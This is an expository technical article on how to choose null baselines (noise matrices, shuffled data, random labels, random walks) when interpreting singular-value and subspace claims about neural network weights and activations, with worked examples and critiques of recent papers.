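# Choosing null baselines for spectral claims about learned representations

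## What is a spectral claim, and what does a null baseline test?

A *spectral claim* is a claim about what a neural network learned, based on singular values, eigenvalues, subspaces or directions that researchers extract from its weights or activations. A network turns an input into an output through a series of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear steps between them. The weights are the numbers in those matrices, which training sets, and the activations are the intermediate results. There are too many weights to read directly, so researchers summarise what the network learned in other ways. They may count how many independent directions a matrix uses, train a small classifier to read a property such as sentiment from the activations, or look for a single direction that seems to stand for an idea such as truthfulness.

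Such claims have quickly become common. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for papers that explicitly use the term "linear representation hypothesis", and counted two new ones in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The hypothesis is that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Many of the papers that Lee and colleagues sorted assume this to justify linear tools, without testing it.

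Each of these summaries also takes some value when the network has learned nothing relevant. For example, a matrix of random numbers still has singular values. Researchers estimate that value with a *null baseline*, or *null*, which is data, a model or a direction built to keep some properties of the real one and destroy the property in question. A statistic's value under the null is its *floor*.

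### The objects

A *weight matrix* W holds the adjustable numbers of one layer. The layer multiplies an incoming list of n numbers by W and outputs a list of m numbers. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new data. This changes each weight matrix, and the *weight update* ΔW is the new matrix minus the old one.

Activations are the values that the network's neurons take while it processes an input. Recording Q neurons over P inputs gives an *activation matrix* with P rows and Q columns. The *covariance* matrix, computed after subtracting each column's mean, measures how each pair of neurons varies together across inputs.

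A matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by a factor σ. These factors are the matrix's *singular values*, and its spectrum is the list of them from largest to smallest (σ₁, σ₂, ...). The sum of their squares is the matrix's total energy. For activations, researchers usually work with the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the squared singular values of the centred activation matrix multiplied by a constant.

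A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression trained on a frozen model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, writes it as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector at one layer, ŷ is the predicted property, and W and b are the probe's own parameters. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model relies on it. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the activations may encode the same information in different terms. Lee and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

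A *concept direction* is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. They use it to read the concept or to steer the model by adding the vector to its activations. It is usually computed as a difference of means, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives as the average activation over prompts that show the concept minus the average over prompts that do not. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several alternatives, including the difference between a single pair of prompts and the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) of many such differences. All of these methods return a direction, even if it represents no concept. For example, if a set of prompts is split into two groups at random, the groups' mean activations will still differ, and that difference gives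 a direction.

### Four ways to count directions

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. For trained networks this is nearly useless, because almost no singular value is exactly zero. Researchers therefore use softer counts, and four of them recur in the literature. Take a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine singular values of 1:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
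|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values at or above a set fraction of the largest, here 1% | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | about 88 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | about 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | about 2.0 |

All hundred singular values exceed the cutoff of 0.1, so the threshold count is 100. The singular values sum to 109, so the strong direction has a share of 10/109 and each weak one has a share of 1/109. The entropy of those shares is about 4.48, and the effective rank is the exponential of that entropy, about 88. The squared singular values sum to 100 + 99 = 199. The participation ratio is 199² / (10,000 + 99), or about 3.9, and the stable rank is 199/100, or 1.99.

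All four measures equal k when a matrix has exactly k nonzero singular values and they are all equal, which is why each can be taken for "the number of directions". They differ on uneven spectra. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) explains why with one formula. Let pᵢ be the share of the energy in direction i, and let R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). R_α is the number of nonzero directions at α = 0, the participation ratio at α = 2, and the stable rank as α goes to infinity. The larger α is, the more the strongest directions dominate. Effective rank is closely related but falls outside this family because its shares are computed from σ instead of σ². For any matrix, R_α stays level or falls as α grows, so the descending order of the example's values (100, 3.9, 2.0) follows from the definition and is not a finding about the example.

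A 100 × 100 matrix with half its energy in one direction and the other half spread thinly over the remaining ninety-nine can accurately be described as either low-rank or high-rank. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) therefore reports both stable rank and effective rank. Stable rank responds to the dominance of a single direction and hardly at all to the tail, while effective rank mostly tracks how many directions carry some weight. How to read either number depends on the value it takes for noise. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the expected eigenvalue distribution for the covariance of a large matrix of independent random entries. It implies that a square noise matrix has a stable rank near a quarter of its size, or 25 for a 100 × 100 matrix, so a value of 2.0 is far from noise. The threshold count for noise is already close to 100, so a count of 100 is not evidence of structure.

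Papers use these names inconsistently, so a reader comparing them has to check the formulas. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, defined effective rank on singular values. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) applies the same entropy formula to eigenvalues; using the squared singular values of the example, that gives about 20 instead of 88. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, which is 3.9 in the example. *Sampling from large matrices* calls stable rank "numerical rank", but Altaf uses "numerical rank" for a thresholded count.

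The measured participation ratio also depends on sample size. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed that if the true value is γ, the value measured from P inputs and Q neurons approximately satisfies 1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ on average. If the true value is 100, for example, measuring it with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons gives about 48. Two models may therefore appear to differ in dimensionality because one was measured on more prompts, so a null for such a comparison has to have the same number of rows and columns as the real data.

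### What a null keeps and what it destroys

Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, describes a null as a distribution that preserves a specified part of the data's structure and destroys the rest. The choice of what to preserve determines what a comparison can show. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), a study of fly brain wiring, gives the general rule that randomisation tests are informative only about the properties they destroy. Shuffling the labels that a probe has to predict, for example, leaves the activations unchanged. If accuracy then falls from 80% to 50%, labels and activations are related. The test doesn't show whether training created the relation, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the network.

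| Null | Keeps | Destroys | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise matrix | Shape and, if needed, overall size | All structure among the entries | Any matrix of this shape gives this value |
| Covariance-matched null (Gaussian samples) | Mean and covariance of the real activations or embeddings | Clusters and everything else beyond covariance | The covariance alone gives this value |
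| Random labels | Inputs, architecture, fitting procedure | The link between inputs and labels | The fitting procedure gives this value whatever the labels |
| Shuffled data | Simple statistics, such as word frequencies | Order or pairing | Those simple statistics and the training recipe suffice |
| Random initialization | Architecture and inputs, sometimes the input embeddings | What training put into the re-randomized weights | Architecture and inputs suffice without training |
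| Random direction | Dimension and length, sometimes covariance | The direction's relation to the concept | Any direction of this kind has the same effect |

One study may need several null baselines. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about how language models explain their own answers, compares its fitted direction with two. The first is a direction fitted by the same procedure on shuffled answer labels, which tests whether the procedure alone can produce the effect. The second is a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the model's activations, which tests whether any typical direction moves the output. The shuffled baseline does not match the original fit perfectly, because shuffling changes which pairs of answer options the data connect, so the paper does not claim that the two have equal degrees of freedom.

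The choice of null also depends on the statistic. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles class labels to get a baseline for decoding accuracy. For measures of whether conditions share parallel coding directions, it scrambles the order of the feature dimensions separately within each condition. This keeps each condition's values but breaks the alignment between conditions, which is what these measures test.

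Nulls range from lenient to strict. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models of biological data and describes the choice of null as one of its most consequential decisions. Its weakest null permutes each embedding feature across genes. A much stricter one permutes the labels that mark which genes regulate which, but only among gene pairs with similar co-expression and connectivity. The strictest audit requires the observed value to exceed the 95th percentile of every null family.

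But a null can be too strict, because one that preserves too much of the data's structure also preserves the claimed property. For example, the participation ratio depends only on the covariance, so a covariance-matched null reproduces it by design and cannot test a claim about it. Quigley instead uses the participation ratio to check whether the null matches the data.

### Three questions that need three nulls

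Papers often conflate three questions: whether there is structure beyond noise, whether training produced it, and whether the content the researcher has in mind produced it. Answering yes to one question does not settle the next.

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time, which reported brain regions that predicted emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for the same kind of artefact in neural networks. In one experiment it trained linear probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. But the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with re-randomized weights did well enough that no layer of the real model was significantly better. A plausible reason is that a random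 network still maps the same word to similar numbers, so the average over a sentence retains a good deal of information about which words it contains. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the sample was only a thousand sentences and the gap between BERT and the random copies grew in later layers. Beating random guessing shows that the probes' accuracy was not just noise, but it doesn't show that the accuracy came from BERT's training.

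An effect of training can just as easily be mistaken for an effect of what the training data taught. Altaf calls beating a noise matrix "necessary but not sufficient". Preference training on real labels, and on the same data with half the labels swapped at random, produced weight updates of nearly the same stable rank, both far below noise. Training had therefore concentrated the updates almost regardless of what the labels taught. A random-initialization baseline could not have revealed this, because an untrained network has had no training. The control has to go through the same training with nothing relevant to learn, and the value it yields is a *training-dynamics floor*.

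### How far from the floor

Suppose a researcher has one observed value and K values from independent draws of the null. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed value is just one more draw, equally likely to land at any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. That gives the *permutation p-value*:

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the observed one) / (K + 1)

When a small value supports the claim, as with stable rank, we count the null values that are no larger than the observed one. The 1 in the numerator counts the observed value itself. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that the formula becomes a simple proportion when the list of permutations includes the unpermuted data.

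Leaving the 1s out produces too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed this in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, using examples from genetics, where software often reported the plain proportion of null values that reach the observed one. With 20 draws and a 5% cutoff, that practice gives a false-positive rate of 2/21, or nearly 10%. With 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even when no gene differs between the groups, and those p-values stay at zero after any correction for multiple testing. The same problem arises when someone tests every neuron in a large model.

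The correct formula is valid for any number of draws K, but K limits how small p can get. The minimum is 1/21 with 20 draws and 1/101 with 100. Shuffling labels for a probe takes much less compute than retraining a model, and with three retrained copies p cannot fall below 0.25. Quigley uses ten draws for most nulls and three retrained models per method for shuffled text, and reports distances from the null mean in standard deviations, with three as a conventional threshold. This avoids the limit on p but relies on a standard deviation estimated from very few values.

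A small p-value says that the real value differs from the floor and leaves open by how much. For that one can ask what fraction of the distance from noise to the real result the null already covers. The fraction has no standard name; *floor share* will do:

floor share = (null value − untrained or noise value) / (real value − untrained or noise value)

If the stable rank is 25 for noise, 2 after training on real labels, and 5 after training on random labels, the floor share is (5 − 25) / (2 − 25), or about 0.87. Most of the drop therefore also occurs with random labels, which have no pattern to learn, and only the remaining 13% can be evidence about the labels.

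The floor share looks like a percentage, but it can be negative or exceed 100%. Quigley computes a close variant for word embeddings, using each model's departure from its own covariance-matched null instead of the differences above. For skip-gram, a method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, one estimate of dimension gave a share of 1.29 because models trained on shuffled text fell further below their null than the model trained on real text. For GloVe, another word-embedding method, a measure of curvature gave −0.87 because shuffled text moved the statistic in the opposite direction from real text. Reading a share as "the part that comes from training alone" assumes that the contributions of training and content are additive, and values like these suggest that they may not be.

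The floor share is unstable when its denominator, the difference between the noise and real-model values, is small. If noise gives 25 and the real model gives 24, a null value of 24.5 produces a floor share of 0.5, but two more runs of the same null at 23.5 and 25.5 would produce shares of 1.5 and −0.5. Quigley therefore interprets the share only where the original model's departure from its null is clear.

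## How much low-rank structure does pure noise produce?

A single matrix of independent random numbers has little low-rank structure, and random matrix theory predicts its singular values so closely that a researcher rarely needs to simulate it. Noise that accumulates over time has much more. If a network's weights took purely random steps, one direction would account for about 61% of the variance of their path. That figure, rather than zero, is the baseline for a claim that training is "nearly one-dimensional".

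### One matrix of independent entries

Fill a matrix of n rows and m columns (n ≥ m) with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance σ², and divide it by √n. Let q = m/n. As the matrix grows, the histogram of its singular values settles into a fixed shape, the Marchenko–Pastur law. The singular values lie between two edges:

x_min = σ(1 − √q) and x_max = σ(1 + √q)

The density between them, in the form used by Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, is

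g(x) = √((x² − x_min²)(x_max² − x²)) / (πqσ²x)

The singular values of a square noise matrix run from 0 to 2σ. If the matrix has a hundred times as many rows as columns, they all fall between 0.9σ and 1.1σ.

The upper edge explains why a square noise matrix has a stable rank near a quarter of its size. The squared singular values sum to about mσ² and the largest is about σ²(1 + √q)², so their ratio, the stable rank, is m/(1 + √q)². The formula gives 250 for a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix and 444 for a 4,000 × 1,000 one.

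The participation ratio of noise is a special case of the sample-size formula of Chun and colleagues. If the data vary equally in all d dimensions, with variance 1, the eigenvalues of the covariance of n samples average 1 and their squares average 1 + d/n. The participation ratio is therefore

d² / (d(1 + d/n)) = d / (1 + d/n)

With 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions this gives 500, although the true value is 1,000.

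Pure noise therefore scores very differently on the four rank measures. For the same 1,000 × 1,000 noise matrix, the threshold count at 1% is about 987, the effective rank about 805, the participation ratio about 500 and the stable rank about 250. A trained matrix of that size with a stable rank of 240 is barely distinguishable from noise on that measure, while an effective rank of 240 would be a large departure from noise.

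The edge is exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite one the largest singular value fluctuates around it from draw to draw, following the Tracy–Widom distribution, and the fluctuations shrink as n^(−2/3). Nishikawa and colleagues use a cutoff for squared singular values that allows for this:

σ²[(1 + √q)² + t·n^(−2/3)·q^(−1/6)·(1 + √q)^(4/3)]

Here t is the value that a Tracy–Widom variable exceeds with a chosen probability, set at 10%. This makes t about 0.45, which raises the cutoff for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix from 4σ² to only 4.01σ². The choice of 10% matters more than the correction, because in a model with a hundred weight matrices of pure noise, about ten would show a false outlier.

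Noise can also mask a real signal. Suppose the matrix is noise plus one planted direction of strength θ. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found a sharp threshold for problems of this kind, which here lies at θ = σq^(1/4). Below it, the planted direction produces no outlier, and the top singular vector is almost unrelated to it. Above it, one singular value separates from the rest and, when σ = 1, appears at √((1 + θ²)(q + θ²))/θ.

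For a square matrix the threshold is 1, half the noise edge of 2. A planted direction of strength 2 produces a singular value of 2.5, which overstates its strength, and the squared cosine between the observed and planted directions is only 0.75. These formulas hold well at realistic sizes. In simulations with 500 × 1,000 matrices and planted strengths of 3 and 2, Nishikawa and colleagues measured squared cosines of 0.941 and 0.860, against predictions of 0.940 and 0.861.

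That one direction of strength 2 also lowers the stable rank of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix from 250 to 161, although it holds only 0.4% of the matrix's energy.

Trained layers usually have outliers. Of the 1,024 singular values in the first layer of a small image classifier, Nishikawa and colleagues counted 51 above the cutoff after training on handwritten digits and 226 after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. But σ is unknown for a trained matrix, so they had to estimate it from the same singular values they were testing. A second estimation method gave counts of 47 and 260.

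### Parallel analysis

A researcher who doesn't trust the formulas can simulate the null instead. The psychologist John Horn proposed this in 1965, under the name *parallel analysis*, for deciding how many factors to keep in questionnaire data. A common rule kept every component whose eigenvalue exceeded 1, the average for a correlation matrix. But with 1,000 respondents and 100 unrelated questions, the noise eigenvalues run from about 0.47 to 1.73, so the rule keeps nearly half the components.

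Horn's procedure is short:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real data's correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Generate many random data sets with the same number of rows and columns, and do the same for each.
3. At each position in the list, average the random eigenvalues. Many later users take the 95th percentile instead.
4. Go down the real list and keep components until one fails to exceed the random value at its position.

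For activations, step 2 can use the real data by randomly shuffling each neuron's values across inputs, independently of the other neurons. This keeps each neuron's distribution, however skewed, and destroys the correlations between neurons.

Parallel analysis tends to miss weak components that come after a strong one. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always sum to the number of variables, so a dominant first component leaves less variance for the others, while the random data used for comparison have no such component. The test is also easy to pass, because it only rules out the explanation that the neurons are uncorrelated. Neurons in an untrained network are already correlated when it processes real text or images, because the inputs are correlated.

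### When independent noise is the wrong null

Both the Marchenko–Pastur law and Gaussian parallel analysis assume independent entries, but training makes the entries depend on each other. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), whose *SETOL* theory relates weight spectra to a network's performance, write that trained weight matrices are "clearly not simply random matrices" because they encode correlations from the data. A test on trained weights is therefore almost certain to reject the null. Larger networks also tend to have long-tailed spectra, which the Marchenko–Pastur law fits poorly. Nishikawa and colleagues limited their tests to three architectures for which earlier researchers had rejected the hypothesis of such tails.

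The problem is worse for weight updates, because the optimizer also shapes the noise. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) studied two language models with 51 and 124 million parameters. Xu took the change in all the weights between checkpoints 200 steps apart and stacked ten consecutive changes into a matrix with ten rows and over 100 million columns. For this shape, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that noise eigenvalues have a spread of about 0.1% of their mean, but the measured spread was between roughly 26% and 69%. In the larger model, the detector flagged every eigenvalue as signal (the paper reports seven, although the window holds ten).

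Xu attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step using a running average of its past squared gradients and so makes the noise larger in some directions than in others. That is probably not the whole explanation, because *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), Xu's later theory paper, estimates that even noise shaped by Adam should spread the eigenvalues by only about 3%. Successive updates may share a real direction. They may also differ in length, which spreads the eigenvalues even when the updates are perpendicular.

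As an alternative detector, Xu places the boundary between signal and noise at the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values. In the smaller model, the largest ratio was about 1.75, between the second and third values, which gave a "signal rank" of 2. The evidence that this isn't an artefact is weak. The method returns a rank for any list of unequal numbers, and the claim that noise would give ratios near 1 relies on the same law that had just failed.

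Xu partly concedes this in the later paper, calling the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold "vacuous" for such short windows and reinterpreting the largest ratio as a gap between stronger and weaker signals. But this reinterpretation rests on an assumed noise level, calculated from the learning rate and batch size. The printed threshold of about 1.3 doesn't follow from the paper's formula, which gives about 0.000003 for the stated inputs. A measured noise level would be more convincing. It could be estimated, for example, by restarting training from the same checkpoint with different batches and seeing how much the updates differ.

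For weight matrices, shuffling the trained matrix's own entries gives a better null than Gaussian noise, because it keeps every weight's value and destroys only the arrangement. Prakash and Martin (2026) apply this null in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, does well on new ones. They kept training long after that point, until performance on new examples fell again. At each checkpoint they shuffled each layer's weights, fitted a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the shuffled matrix, and counted the eigenvalues beyond the curve's edge plus a Tracy–Widom allowance.

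One of their networks was a three-layer classifier trained on 1,000 images of digits. Before it generalised, the shuffled first layer matched the fitted curve closely. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.012, and there were no outliers. There were still no outliers when test accuracy peaked. After performance collapsed, the gap was 0.304 and there were nine outliers.

Shuffling had removed any pattern of connections, so those nine outliers came from the values of the weights, probably from a few very large ones. A researcher who compared the collapsed layer with Gaussian noise would set the baseline at zero outliers when it should be nine. Prakash and Martin use the outliers as a warning of overfitting, but they are just as useful for checking the null. Prakash and Martin also found many in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, so the outliers occur beyond toy networks.

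Shuffling can also mislead, because it evens out the rows and columns. If one neuron in a layer has unusually large weights throughout, the real matrix will have a spectral outlier that the shuffled one lacks, whether or not the neuron learned anything interesting.

### Noise that accumulates along a path

Researchers often study training by saving the weights at intervals and applying principal component analysis (PCA) to them. In this setting, pure noise puts a very large share of the variance in the first few components, so finding most of the variance there does not by itself show that training happens in a few dimensions.

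If weights take n steps of length 1, each in a random direction, in a space with far more than n dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other. PCA on the steps therefore finds almost no low-rank structure. With 100 steps, each component holds about 1% of the variance. PCA on the positions finds much more, because each position includes all the steps before it.

Because the steps are perpendicular, the squared distance between the positions at times s and t is |t − s|. The total variance (the sum of squared distances from the average position) is the sum of squared distances over all pairs of positions, divided by n, which comes to (n² − 1)/6.

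Second, the dot product of positions s and t is the number of steps that they share, which is the smaller of s and t. After centring, the eigenvectors of this matrix of dot products are cosine waves in time. The k-th wave makes k half-cycles over the path and has the eigenvalue

λ_k = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

Third, dividing by the total variance gives the share of the k-th component:

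ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore holds 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Twelve components hold 95%. These shares don't depend on the number of dimensions or the number of steps. The participation ratio of a long random walk is 2.5, even in a billion dimensions. The first component is half a cosine cycle, so it mainly separates early positions from late ones.

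Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived this result and checked it by simulating 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Their printed formula for the total omits the centring and would by itself give 20% for the first component, but they reach 6/π² by requiring the shares to sum to 1. The result also holds when steps are more likely in some directions than others, provided the noise covers many more dimensions than there are steps.

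Other kinds of motion change the floor. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes no difference on a long path but concentrates the variance of a short one slightly. A pull towards a fixed point spreads the variance over more components once the walk is far enough out for the pull to balance the noise, because the walk then wanders at a constant distance from that point. Even a small steady drift raises the first component's share. On a path of 100 steps, a drift of 8% of each step's random length raises the share from 61% to 70%, and a drift of about 25% raises it to 90%.

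Real training can look much like this. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, over 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. The component variances generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially near the end of training. They read this as a random walk with a strong drift. A linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 looked more like a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point.

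### Grokking paths against the random walk

This floor is relevant to a claim about grokking. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks: SCAN, where the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and Dyck, where it outputs the nesting depth of brackets. In runs that grokked, the first component accounted for 70–90% of the variance of a weight matrix's path. In controls trained without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, it accounted for 15–30%. Xu concluded that the concentration is specific to grokking.

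Xu built a sensible random-walk null from synthetic paths with the same step lengths as the real ones but random directions. The grokking runs exceeded it by more than three standard deviations. Xu reports only this distance, not the null's value, which should be near 61% if the steps were roughly equal in length.

The observed 70–90% is modestly above that floor. Independent points would give about 1% for a path of 100 snapshots, so the random walk covers between 67% and 87% of the distance from independent points to the real result. We call this percentage its floor share. The remaining excess is evidence of a persistent direction, though the drift calculation above shows that the direction could be a weak one.

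The 15–30% in the controls is far below the 61% floor, so these paths are less concentrated than a random walk and can't serve as examples of noise. They probably double back a good deal. The feed-forward weights of the grokking runs, at 40–60%, are also below the floor, yet Xu reports that all the weight matrices in the deepest layer exceed the null. Both can be true only if unequal step lengths pushed the null well below 61%, which is a good reason to report the null's value.

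Weight decay is also a problem because it differs between the two groups. In the Dyck runs that Xu analysed with PCA, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. Without a gradient, the weights would move in a straight line towards zero, losing 63% of their initial size in 1,000 steps, and one component would explain 100% of the variance. Some of the gap between 70–90% and 15–30% may come from this shrinkage alone. A random walk with matched step lengths can't rule that out because it doesn't include the shrinkage. A better control would have the same weight decay but no grokking, as in runs trained on random labels.

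*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) trained transformers on six arithmetic operations, two of which never grokked even with weight decay. The first component held 68–83% of the variance, which Xu puts at 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk null. Those figures are consistent with a null near 61% and a standard deviation of a little over one percentage point. Random walks in so many dimensions hardly vary, so even a small difference from the null can be many standard deviations.

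It is unclear whether the share in that paper differed between conditions that grokked and those that didn't. The abstract gives 68–83% for all 36 conditions, including the operations that never grokked and the runs without weight decay. The body gives that range only for the grokking conditions, but describes the share in runs without weight decay as "moderately high" too. That is hard to reconcile with the 15–30% in the other paper.

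The result also depends on whether one analyses positions or steps. When Xu applied the ten-update window to the four operations that grok, the steps were more concentrated in the runs without weight decay. The largest ratio between neighbouring singular values averaged 2.83 in those runs, against 1.40 with weight decay. The claim that grokking is low-dimensional is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies the matrix.

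The chance level for another result from that study depends almost entirely on dimension. Xu applied the gradient steps from two batches of data in both orders and measured the difference between the two end points, which reflects the curvature of the loss. The part of this difference perpendicular to the main directions of the path had 1.000 of its total length. But the path's subspace had at most 24 of about 290,000 dimensions, so the figure for a random vector would be 0.99996. Xu's comparison with random subspaces is more informative. The path's subspace held 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the difference as a random one did, so the difference was slightly less perpendicular to the path than expected by chance.

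### Noise in the gradient

A random walk is a null for the path as a whole. To test a claim that a subspace moves over time, a more direct control is to measure the subspace twice at the same point in training.

*No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) did this for GaLore, a method that saves memory when training language models. GaLore computes the strongest r directions of a weight matrix's gradient, trains within them for a while, and then recomputes them. In Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, Thomas found that each new subspace was almost perpendicular to the previous one, at 96.7–99.6% of the maximum possible distance. This differs from the usual picture of a subspace that drifts slowly while the method follows it.

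A large apparent rotation could mean very fast movement or very noisy measurement. To distinguish the two, Thomas took a trained model with 160 million parameters, split a single batch of data into two halves, and computed the top 128 directions from each half. The two estimates differed by 0.725 of the maximum distance with no training between them, compared with 0.742 across a full interval of training at the same model size. About 98% of the apparent rotation was therefore present without any further training.

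The two figures come from different states of the model, so Thomas repeated the same-step measurement at five points during training and got 0.64–0.71. That lowers the proportion to between 86% and 96%. The same-step control also uses half-batches, which give noisier estimates than whole batches, so it would overstate the noise somewhat if the measurement across time used whole batches.

The maximum distance is a poor reference point because even unrelated subspaces overlap by chance. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the proportions Thomas gives for this model, are at about 0.80 of the maximum. The observed 0.725 is therefore closer to random than it looks. Thomas still found that both halves reproduced about 39 of the 128 directions on average, from 31 to 48 depending on the layer.

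The gradient's spectrum explains the other 89. Up to about 20 directions hold half of the gradient's energy. After them the singular values decline smoothly, and at the cutoff of 128 each is only about 0.5% larger than the next. When singular values are that close, a tiny change in the data can rotate their directions freely among themselves. The computation always returns 128 directions, but those outside the reproducible core depend largely on the sample.

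Thomas concludes that the weaker directions in the rest of the gradient still carry real signal, spread so evenly that no particular set of 128 stands out. If the rest were pure sampling noise, averaging N gradients would shrink it as N^(−1/2), but when Thomas averaged up to 64, it shrank only as about N^(−1/4). Most of this difference remained after Thomas shuffled the documents to break up correlations within each one.

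More data therefore doesn't produce a stable subspace, and stabilising it artificially doesn't seem to help the model either. In the billion-parameter model, averaging the directions over ten thousand steps still left each new subspace at 84% of the maximum distance from the last. Lengthening the averaging window from short to very long barely changed how well the model predicted text.

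## What spectra does training on random labels produce?

Training on random labels produces spectra that differ clearly from noise, but the size of the difference varies widely between networks. In the first layer of one digit classifier, random labels moved the effective rank more than twice as far from its untrained value as real labels did. In the first layer of a network that learned modular addition, random labels moved it only about a tenth as far as real labels did.

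In this baseline, the whole network trains on randomly assigned labels, with everything else unchanged. No rule connects the inputs to the labels, so the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new inputs.

### Why the weights line up with the data

Random labels carry no information about the inputs, but the inputs still shape the weights. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that first-layer weights come to vary along the same directions as the data. More precisely, if w is the weight vector of a randomly chosen first-layer neuron after training, the principal directions of the data are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of w over many training runs.

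The proof assumes mean-zero Gaussian inputs and initial weights with no preferred direction. Its main idea is a symmetry argument that flips the sign of every input's component along one principal direction of the data.

1. The flipped inputs are as likely as the originals, because a centred Gaussian is symmetric along each principal direction.
2. They are also as likely to occur with the same labels, because the labels are independent of the inputs.
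3. Flipped initial weights are as likely as the originals, because their distribution is the same in all directions.
4. The network responds to an input x only through the products w·x, which stay the same if both w and x flip. Each step of gradient descent on the flipped problem is therefore the mirror image of the original step.

Flipped trained weights are therefore exactly as likely as unflipped ones. The flip reverses the sign of the covariance between w's component along the flipped direction and its component along any other principal direction. But this covariance must also stay the same, so it is zero. If all these covariances are zero, the data's principal directions are eigenvectors of the weight covariance.

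Step 2 fails for real labels because a flipped picture of a ship may no longer look like a ship. Step 4 holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) but not for Adam, which rescales each weight separately and so doesn't treat all directions alike.

The result seems to hold beyond the cases the proof covers. In a small image classifier that Maennel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the first-layer filters stayed closely aligned with the principal directions of the image patches, whether the labels were random or real. Their explanation for the real-label case is that a 3 × 3 pixel patch reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows.

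Alignment alone is a weak property, because untrained weights have it too. If the weights vary equally in every direction, any set of perpendicular axes will serve as eigenvectors. Training makes the variances unequal, but the proof doesn't determine their sizes. Maennel and colleagues measured them by training a small network 50 times on synthetic data whose variances ran from 0.1 to 3.0. As the variance of the data increased, the variance of the weights rose and then fell. They suggest, without a formal argument, that learning is faster in high-variance directions, but that training limits the strongest ones, which would otherwise dominate the rest.

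A network's first layer can therefore differ from noise along directions that look meaningful, even if the labels contribute nothing. If a classifier's strongest first-layer directions match the principal components of its images, that isn't evidence that the classifier learned those directions from the classes.

### What a random-label network learns anyway

The aligned weights are useful for other tasks. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, an image classifier, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. The pretrained network fitted the new images faster than one trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Part of this advantage could come from weight size, because training with the usual classification loss tends to enlarge the weights, which changes the effective learning rate. But the advantage remained when Maennel and colleagues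 scaled the weights back to their initial overall size before the second round of training.

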